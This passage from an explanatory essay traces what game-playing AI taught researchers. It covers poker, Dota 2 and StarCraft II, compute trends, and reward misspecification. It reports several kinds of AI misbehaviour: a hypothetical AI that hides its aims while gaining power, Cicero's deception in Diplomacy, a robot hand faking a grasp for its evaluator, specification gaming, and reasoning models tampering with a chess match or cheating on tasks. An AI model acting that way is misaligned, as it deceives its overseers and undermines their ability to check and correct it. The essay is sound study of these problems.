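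Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas people own the power stations and data centres on which an AI depends. The odds games partly answer this objection, because skill can make up for a large disadvantage, but a program missing two knights can struggle against players far below grandmaster level. Yudkowsky's best reply is that an AI need not start the conflict while it is weak. In his 2016 post he described an imaginary AI that wants paperclips but makes none until it controls everything nearby. Unlike a chess program, which has to play with the pieces it has, an AI could work helpfully for years while people gave it money, computers and authority.

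People facing a smarter AI could also use tools. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* compares this to diving. Simple aids such as fins and weights have let divers more than double the depth they can reach unaided, and machines have carried people to the bottom of the ocean. Game matches forbid such help, so they understate what people can do. The obvious tool against a dangerous AI would be another AI, but that AI might have goals of its own. It might also have the same blind spot as the player it was advising if the two were trained in similar ways, since cyclic attacks work on KataGo, Leela Zero and other Go programs that different teams built.

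The most important difference is that people can refuse to play. Lee had agreed to five games and had to move whenever his turn came. Nobody has to build an AI that could defeat humanity, and people who build one can try to give it goals that don't conflict with theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has to build one, and their book calls for an international halt to the development of such systems. Their argument from chess concerns only what happens once a conflict with a much smarter AI exists, so a person can accept it and still think such a conflict is unlikely.

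Refusing is easiest before anyone has built the system, but it requires rival companies and governments to refuse together. Once it exists, people would face Wiener's problem of noticing in time that they need to switch the machine off. Yudkowsky's point about invisible leads matters most here, because an AI gaining an advantage might look like one doing its job well.

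## What did Dota 2, StarCraft II and poker add?

In chess and Go, two players take turns and both see the whole board. Poker players cannot see each other's cards and often face more than one opponent. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, each side sees only the parts of the map near its own units, players act in real time, and a decision may bring a benefit only many minutes later. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and command hundreds of units.

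| Game | Hidden information | Length of a game | Choices at each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | None | About 150 moves | About 250 |
| Two-player no-limit poker | The opponent's cards | Four rounds of betting | Up to about 20,000 bet sizes |
| Dota 2 | Enemy units out of sight | About 20,000 decisions in 45 minutes | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| StarCraft II | Enemy units out of sight | Thousands of actions in 10 minutes | About 10^26 |

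Poker needed new algorithms but surprisingly little compute. For Dota 2, OpenAI mainly ran existing methods at enormous scale, and for StarCraft II, DeepMind combined existing methods with a new way of choosing training opponents. The two video games strengthened the argument that known methods and more compute would greatly advance AI.

### Regret matching

A Go program can look for the best move in a position, but in poker the value of a move also depends on how often the player makes it. Opponents soon learn to call a player who always bluffs and to fold to large bets from one who never does.

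In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why ordinary search fails when information is hidden. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have an expected value of 0, so the program might as well play rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper.

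The safe strategy is to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss and the rules favour neither side, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

A program can find such a strategy by regret matching. For each action a, it keeps a total R(a), its regret at not having played that action more. After every round it updates the total:

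R(a) ← R(a) + u(a) − ū

Here u(a) is the payoff action a would have earned, and ū is the average payoff of the mixture the program was using. In the next round, the program plays each action with a probability proportional to that action's regret, treating negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it plays all actions with equal probability. In the example below, a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and each triple lists rock, paper and scissors in that order.

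| Round | Program's probabilities | Opponent plays | ū | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Paper | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Rock | −1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | Scissors | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | | | |

In round 2, the program plays scissors and loses to rock. Paper would have won, so the regret for paper rises by 1 − (−1) = 2, and the program switches mostly to paper. By round 4, the regrets are equal and the program again plays each option with probability one third, because this opponent happened to play every option once. When two programs learn this way against each other, their strategies may keep fluctuating, but the average of each program's strategies over all rounds approaches the equilibrium.

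Poker programs use an extension called counterfactual regret minimization, which tracks regret at every decision point. After a simulated hand, the program calculates what each alternative to its decisions would have earned. It can do this in self-play because it has access to every player's strategy.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet as many of their chips as they like. The game has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any program to visit them all. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus first made a rough plan for the whole game by solving a smaller version that treated similar bets and similar hands as identical. By the third round of betting, it worked out a finer strategy for the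 rest of the hand, checking that the change would not create a weakness elsewhere that the opponent could exploit. It also extended the plan to cover bets its opponents made that the plan had left out.

Sandholm's group had scrapped an earlier program, Claudico, after it lost to professionals. In January 2017, Libratus played four of the world's best players for 20 days. Communications of the ACM reports that it won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. The match lasted 120,000 hands, so luck was very unlikely to explain a margin that large.

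Their next program, Pluribus, played against five opponents at once. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees safety. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring, trying to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each plan for a different one may end up side by side. Pluribus used much the same methods as Libratus, and they worked, although there was no proof that they would. In one test it beat professionals over 10,000 hands, playing five at a time from a group of 13. Facebook AI, which helped to develop Pluribus, said it would have won about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar.

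Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server. Brown and Sandholm estimated that renting the machine would cost about $144, and noted that the other recent game milestones had used large numbers of servers or graphics processors. Pluribus's success at six-player poker did not test whether a program could form alliances, because poker forbids them. Cicero, a later program from Facebook's parent company, Meta, played Diplomacy, in which players must form alliances.

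### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot, which played one against one, beat professionals in 2017 and prompted Elon Musk to warn about AI. Its successor, OpenAI Five, played the team game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Such methods make an action more likely if it led to a good result, as AlphaGo's self-play stage had done. PPO judges the result against what a value function had predicted, and the difference is the action's advantage, A. It also limits how far one round of training can change the policy, by maximizing

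min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces a ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2, and an action with a probability of 0.10 turned out better than predicted. Training gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.12. The program has to play more games with the new policy before it can go further, so a few lucky results cannot overturn what it has learned.

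OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one network, each controlling one character, called a hero. They played the latest version of themselves in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest. The program earned a reward for winning and smaller rewards for things such as collecting resources. It lost the same amount when the other team did those things.

Dota 2's main difficulty was the length of the game. A program's horizon, roughly how far ahead it takes rewards into account, is T/(1 − γ), where T is the time between decisions and γ is the discount factor. DQN's settings give a horizon of about seven seconds. OpenAI Five made a decision every 0.133 seconds, and a γ of 0.9993 gave it a horizon of about three minutes. It played better when Berner and colleagues continued training with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. It used no search or separate planning system. Like Agent57's results,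 this counts against Stuart Russell's doubts about programs with only basic actions, although OpenAI Five had frequent small rewards.

Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and used up to 1,536 graphics processors for updating the network alone. It took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation in total. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day.

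OpenAI simplified both the game and the program's task. It included only 17 of the 117 heroes, removed items that let a player control several units at once, and used hand-written rules to choose which items to buy. The program received data from the game instead of a picture. At every step, it got all the information that a person has to click around the map to find. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person.

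OpenAI Five's public results were mixed at first. In August 2018 it won a best-of-three series against a strong team that included four former professionals, but OpenAI reported that the system lost the last game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it. It then lost to the professional team paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese stars at The International, Dota 2's world championship, according to Dot Esports. These defeats came about two months into the training run. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

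OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun, but it also won 99.0% of the remaining games. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. The tests leave little doubt that OpenAI Five was superhuman at its restricted version of Dota 2, but nobody knows how it would have done with all 117 heroes.

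### AlphaStar and its league

A program trained by self-play can cycle through the same strategies without getting better overall. If a rock-paper-scissors program trains only against its latest version, and that version always plays rock, training produces one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before, so the program appears to improve. StarCraft II has many such cycles among its strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how DeepMind dealt with them by training its program, AlphaStar, in a league.

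The league kept frozen copies of earlier agents, almost 900 by the end. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make strong, often played these copies, especially the ones that still beat them. In one version of the matchmaking rule, an agent that beats an opponent with probability x plays it with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p. If p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so it plays about 76% of its games against the hardest opponent and about 1% against the easiest.

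Other agents, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses. Some played against the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that beat the whole league. An exploiter could rely on a trick that any good player would see through, as long as it worked on its target. The main agents then had to learn to defend against it. Attackers later used a similar idea to beat KataGo, but they did so outside its training, when it could no longer learn from its defeats.

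AlphaStar also relied heavily on human play. It started by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, and later training penalized it for departing from how humans play. Vinyals and colleagues thought it could not have discovered good strategies through self-play alone. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

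After DeepMind showed an early version of AlphaStar in January 2019, players complained about its interface. That version had beaten two professionals in private before losing a live match. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while people have to move a camera, and it could issue bursts of accurate commands that no human player could match. For later tests, DeepMind gave it a camera and a limit of 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) called these "professionally approved conditions".

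DeepMind's own experiments support the complaint about the camera, since AlphaStar did worse when it had to use a camera. They give less support to the complaint about speed. Lowering the limit on actions hurt AlphaStar considerably, but raising it did not help, possibly because the program then spent its training on fast fighting instead of strategy. AlphaStar still had some advantages over people, since it could aim more precisely at places outside the camera's view and never misclicked.

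Under the new conditions, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official server. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the game's three factions and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active European players, which left up to 180 ahead of it. Each final rating was based on only 30 games, against opponents who mostly did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so the ratings don't show how it would have fared against someone who had studied it.

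### AI and compute

Berner and colleagues concluded that scale was the key to OpenAI Five's success. They suggested that the same methods could master any two-sided contest that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. The claim does not cover most real work, because computers cannot simulate it nearly as well.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had already made a broader case for compute. It estimated how much computation went into training well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, which used the most. The amount had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold each year. Doubling every two years, as Moore's law describes for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase over the whole period.

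OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days of compute, so AlphaGo Zero must have used around 1,700. OpenAI Five probably used less than half as much as AlphaGo Zero, despite its reputation for size.

AlphaGo Zero used an exceptional amount of compute, and the trend slowed almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Later estimates of the compute used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, range from somewhat less than AlphaGo Zero's to 1.5 times as much. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest system in spring 2020 would have used over 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

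Compute has grown more slowly since then, but still very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth at 5 times a year for the leading language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. For notable AI systems of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI puts it at 4.4 times a year. Over five years, growing 5 times a year multiplies compute by about 3,000, whereas growing 11.5 times a year would multiply it by about 200,000.

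### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this kind of history. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps in the short run, but that progress eventually stalls. In his view, the breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to take advantage of more computation. The lesson is bitter because researchers want the methods based on human understanding to win.

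Sutton's first two examples were chess and Go. Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. They replied that brute force was not a general strategy. A similar pattern followed in Go twenty years later. Early Go programmers had used human knowledge to avoid search, but Sutton wrote that these efforts "proved irrelevant, or worse" once programs could search effectively on a large scale. He gave equal credit to learning by self-play, which also uses computation to improve play.

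AlphaGo Zero fits Sutton's argument very well. Deep Blue fits only half of it, since its knowledge of chess came from people. AlphaStar, released later that year, is evidence against it because it depended on human games. Sutton could answer that human knowledge helps only for a time and that a larger AlphaStar would not need it. He may be right, but he set no time limit, so a single system can hardly prove him wrong.

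The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people now applied their ingenuity to designing the network, choosing the training data and deciding how training should proceed. Image-recognition networks, for instance, can recognize an object wherever it appears because their designers gave them a structure that makes this possible. He called it "sleight of hand" to treat such systems as having succeeded without human knowledge.

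The game programs support his point. Part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from a better network design, and OpenAI's staff chose OpenAI Five's rewards and made over twenty major changes during training. A new copy trained from scratch with the final design used a fifth of the compute and beat the original in more than 98% of games. But Sutton's essay accepts a few built-in principles like the one in image networks. The two men disagree partly about how much human design a method can contain and still count as general.

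Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford this approach, and that Moore's law was slowing down. He was right about the cost. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Most of the recent growth in compute therefore comes from higher spending rather than the falling prices on which Sutton based his argument. Brooks thought this was unsustainable, but companies have so far kept paying.

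### What it meant for AI timelines

OpenAI's 2018 post said that the trend in compute made it "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities", and that work on safety and misuse should start at once. The post gave no date for advanced AI, but the trend suggested that it would arrive earlier, since anyone who had assumed that compute would grow with Moore's law now had reason to expect much larger systems within a few years.

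Others thought the finding could just as well justify later dates. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses two of them. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined what would happen if experiments kept growing at that rate, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, stressed that the growth would soon have to stop. Garfinkel also argued that, because people already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, if compute had grown far more than they realized, it probably deserved more of the credit and better algorithms deserved less. Progress would then slow a lot once companies could no longer afford to scale up so quickly.

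*On AI and Compute* accepted most of this but asked what would happen if AI's compute overtook the human brain's before the trend ended. Carey had proposed the compute needed to run a brain for 18 years as a milestone. A system that used that much compute as well as a brain does might match an 18-year-old. Based on estimates of the brain's computing power collected by AI Impacts, the post expected AI projects to "comfortably reach and exceed it".

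Garfinkel's point about the end of the trend has held up better than his point about algorithms. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimated that AlphaZero, a year later, needed an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute to reach the same level, so better methods were contributing a great deal, at least in Go. The brain milestone is harder to use as a forecast, because it gives a date for having enough compute but not for finding an algorithm that can use it to learn as well as a child does.

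## What did games reveal about AI systems pursuing the wrong goal?

Researchers found through games that a capable AI system can pursue the wrong goal even when nobody intends harm and the program runs as written. Norbert Wiener had warned of this in 1960, but his war-game machine was only a thought experiment. By 2016 researchers had real systems with this problem that they could film, measure and run again. They also found that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct.

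### The CoastRunners boat

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal set of tests for racing games and rewarded its RL agent based on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

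In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a boat-racing agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

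A hypothetical example shows why circling can score more than finishing. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and the game stops after 120 seconds. A boat that races properly hits 30 targets and finishes after 100 seconds, scoring 3,000 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets on each 10-second circle, so it scores 3,600 points in 12 circles. Both boats score 30 points a second, but the racing boat stops scoring when it finishes.

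A designer could add a bonus for finishing, but with these numbers it would have to be more than 600 points. If the game lasted 300 seconds, the circling boat would score 9,000 and the bonus would have to be more than 6,000. Even then, an agent that discounted distant rewards as heavily as DQN did might not learn to finish, because the bonus would have almost no effect on what it did early in the race.

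Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as a case of reward shaping, which means giving small rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which behavior is best unless it takes a particular form, called potential-based. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), the potential, and rewards only the change in it:

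shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the boat's distance along the course and γ is set to 1 for simplicity, a boat that moves from 300 metres to 400 earns 100 points, and it loses 100 if it goes back. A boat that circles back to its starting point therefore earns nothing overall. With targets that keep reappearing, no points are deducted on the way back, so a boat can keep adding to its score by circling.

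The game's makers, not OpenAI, had designed the scoring, and it presumably worked well enough for human players, who already knew they were in a race.

### A list of specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, compiled a public list of such cases from earlier lists and examples that people sent in. She and her colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had about 60 examples in 2020. A 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, 25 of which come from games. Three more are borderline, such as a soccer robot that learned to vibrate against the ball because it earned a reward for each touch. Most of the others involve robots, simulated creatures or evolved programs.

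Several of the game cases are as strange as the boat:

- A program called PlayFun paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.
- In Q*bert, an evolved player lured an enemy off a cliff, which earned enough points for an extra life, and then did the same thing forever.
- An agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second.
- An evolved tic-tac-toe player made invalid moves so far from the rest of the board that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

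The 40% share doesn't measure how often games produce this failure compared with other tasks, because people submit cases they find striking, and anyone watching a game can see what its designers wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a loophole in an Atari game has succeeded if researchers are using the game only to test learning algorithms. Exploits are a problem when people want the task itself done. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. AlphaGo's move 37 was just as unexpected, but DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win at Go and had rewarded it for winning. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a correct objective matters more as algorithms improve, because a strong learner can find a loophole that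 a weak one would miss.

### Hide-and-seek

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, the same training taught agents both skills that the researchers admired and ways to exploit the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the agents for winning at hide-and-seek, not for using tools. Each time one team improved, the other had to adapt, and the researchers counted six phases of strategy. For example, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

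The agents also found flaws in the simulated physics. Agents moved by applying forces to themselves, and this still worked when they stood on a box and held on to it, so seekers "surfed" on boxes to the hiders. Hiders found a way to remove the ramps from the play area. Without a penalty for leaving that area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly.

The reward did not distinguish between climbing a ramp and surfing on a box, since both helped seekers find hiders. People can tell them apart because they know how real boxes behave. The study is good evidence that competition can produce complicated skills from a simple objective, but it also shows that designers cannot count on getting only the skills they had in mind.

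### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its designers have chosen the right reward, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of it.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. A program generated the levels, so the agent had to learn general skills rather than memorize a route. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dealt with the obstacles competently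 but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same reward. More training on those levels could not have separated the two goals, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Going right often leads past the coin, so the agent collected it in many test levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A researcher who looked only at how often the agent got the coin could easily have concluded that it had partly learned the right goal.

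Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just going right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the value function, which PPO trains alongside the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

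To distinguish goal misgeneralization from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that an agent pursuing some goal produced it, with probability p_agt(τ). The other is that the path came from a "device", a policy that isn't directed at any goal, with probability p_dev(τ). By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average,

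p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Researchers calculated the probability that an agent's path through a small grid world was goal-directed. The probability was 0.9999 when they moved the goal and the agent went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 when they moved the starting point and the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in the game CoinRun they had to judge the agent's goal from its behavior.

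The CoinRun agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on, whereas the boat scored better than people. OpenAI needed a better reward for the boat, but CoinRun already had the right reward and needed more varied levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level were enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere.

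More varied training did not always help so quickly. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The designers of these games knew which coincidence to remove from training, but people might not notice such a coincidence in a more complicated task.

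### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

A game that rewards players for misleading each other makes it harder to judge whether a system is pursuing the wrong goal. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate privately before each round of moves, and the rules let them break their promises. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, combined a language model with a planning system. In 2022 it played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

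Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. They had trained it to write messages that matched its planned moves, though it could later change its plans. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this description in *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to support England there and told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception. Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project and that its models could only play Diplomacy.

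Park and colleagues have the better case on the facts. A later change of plan could explain many broken promises, but it is a poor explanation for one made after the agreement to attack. The example is weaker evidence that Cicero had the wrong goal, because misleading England is good Diplomacy and Meta wanted Cicero to win. But Meta also wanted an honest player, and it relied on a proxy for honesty, which was whether a message matched Cicero's current plan. Messages that match the plan can still leave a partner with a false belief.

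### Learning a goal from human comparisons

OpenAI's post about the boat suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it from going in circles. Six months later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that people could teach an agent a goal by judging its behavior, without writing a reward at all. Paul Christiano, who later debated takeoff with Yudkowsky, worked on this with Amodei and researchers at DeepMind. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

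1. The agent plays, and RL trains it to maximize a predicted reward that comes from a second neural network, the reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's play, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices.

The reward model gives each moment of play a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

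e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the first clip's total reward, R₁, is 2 and the second's, R₂, is 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 0.73. If the person prefers the second, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings, with clips as the players and the person's choice as the result of the game. A difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

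"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) tested whether agents could learn the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper from human judgments, without seeing the score. For each game, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of short clips of the agent playing, taking three to five seconds per comparison. At the American minimum wage, this cost roughly $36 a game, compared with $25 for computing. The agents learned a good deal on most games. In the driving game Enduro, they did better than an agent trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert, they never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing to judge.

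The method also worked for goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same task and got a less elegant backflip.

Learned rewards also had loopholes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

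Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI then tested how agents exploit a reward model that has stopped learning. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), they froze reward models from successful training runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of the nine games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. In Hero, for instance, the frozen model rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider, and in Montezuma's Revenge it rewarded the agent for moving as if to grab a key without grabbing it.

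Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation when the comparisons continued throughout training, because the annotator could mark down each new trick as it appeared. In most of these experiments, however, the annotator was a program that judged clips by the true game score. Human annotators did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They sometimes trapped the agent in pointless repetition when they tried to encourage promising behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalized dying, although the game's score does not.

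OpenAI applied the same approach to language models in 2019 and later used it to train ChatGPT. People compared written answers instead of clips. In one early run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, the mistake Samuel had imagined for his checkers program. A second reversed sign kept the text fluent, so the model learned to write obscene text instead of gibberish.

Learning from comparisons made it practical to train systems on goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful. But it rewards what people approve of, which may differ from what they would want if they could check everything. It is also only a partial fix for cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which models that had learned to exploit their training tasks also became more deceptive. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but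 not from more complicated tasks.

### Reasoning models and a chess match

The CoastRunners agent found its lagoon by trial and error over many games, but newer systems can work out an exploit during a single task. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, asked language models to beat a much stronger chess program and let them operate the computer that ran the match. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, sometimes tampered with the match instead of trying to outplay the program, although nobody had suggested it. Older models generally tried this only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

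Palisade asked the models to win and did not forbid tampering, so the tampering was partly the result of a badly specified task. But a person given the same request would understand that it meant playing chess. Unlike DQN, which could act only inside its game, the models could also interfere with the computer running the match.

Similar behavior now appears in much larger tests of practical work. According to Rogero, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of programming tasks in 2026.

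### Are these just bugs?

A skeptic can reasonably say that most of these cases are ordinary programming errors in toy settings. The boat did what it was rewarded for, and OpenAI could have changed the reward as soon as someone watched a race. Many of the other cases depend on simulator bugs, which don't exist in the real world. People who worry about AI have also given a lot of weight to a few memorable examples. The AI Incident Database lists the boat as an incident that happened after deployment, although the boat was only part of an experiment.

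Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is the designers' simplifications rather than the bug. Designers always simplify, and a system that searches hard for reward can exploit whatever they left out. One simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking, because its designer had wrongly assumed that the simulated physics was sound. Similarly, the designers of a traffic management system might assume, without realizing it, that the routing software has no security holes, and so not think to check.

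Poor proxies also cause problems outside simulators and without AI. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* discusses the boat alongside universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their rankings.

This reply refutes the claim that the problem will disappear outside games. It is less clear whether the problem gets worse as systems improve, as Krakovna and colleagues expect. Rogero, who writes for Yudkowsky's institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that study results are mixed on whether they cheat more often.

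The game cases don't show that such failures would be catastrophic. The boat could not hide what it was doing or stop anyone from retraining it, and its failure was obvious within one race. The robot hand was just as harmless, but it is a more worrying example because its training had rewarded it for misleading the person who checked its work.

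## Did the game results change what companies, governments and the public did?

Game results changed some decisions, mostly by leading people to spend more on AI. South Korea's president tied new AI funding to AlphaGo, and OpenAI's work on Dota 2 convinced its founders that they needed far more money. The best-known efforts of those years to make AI safer have a weaker connection to games. Most came before AlphaGo was public, and the people behind them gave other reasons for their work.

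In the table, "documented" means someone who took part in or advised on the decision cited the game result around that time. "Plausible" means the timing fits and there is some indirect evidence. "Unsupported" means the dates or the participants' own words suggest another cause.

| Decision or reaction | Game result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys DeepMind, January 2014 | Atari, December 2013 | Plausible |
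| Google agrees to an ethics board, January 2014 | Atari, December 2013 | Unsupported |
| Puerto Rico meeting and open letter, January 2015 | Atari, December 2013 | Unsupported |
| OpenAI's founding, December 2015 | AlphaGo, announced January 2016 | Unsupported |
| OpenAI seeks much more money for compute, 2017 | Dota 2 | Documented |
| Elon Musk's warning, August 2017 | Dota 2 | Documented |
| South Korea's AI funding, March 2016 | AlphaGo | Documented for the timing, plausible for the amount |
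| China's national AI plan, July 2017 | AlphaGo | Plausible |
| A lasting rise in public fear of AI | AlphaGo | Unsupported |

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, about seven weeks after DeepMind had shown its Atari program at a major machine-learning conference. A common account is that the Atari work led to the sale. The price was never made official. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, while The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* puts it at $650 million and says DeepMind had done nothing of note by then.

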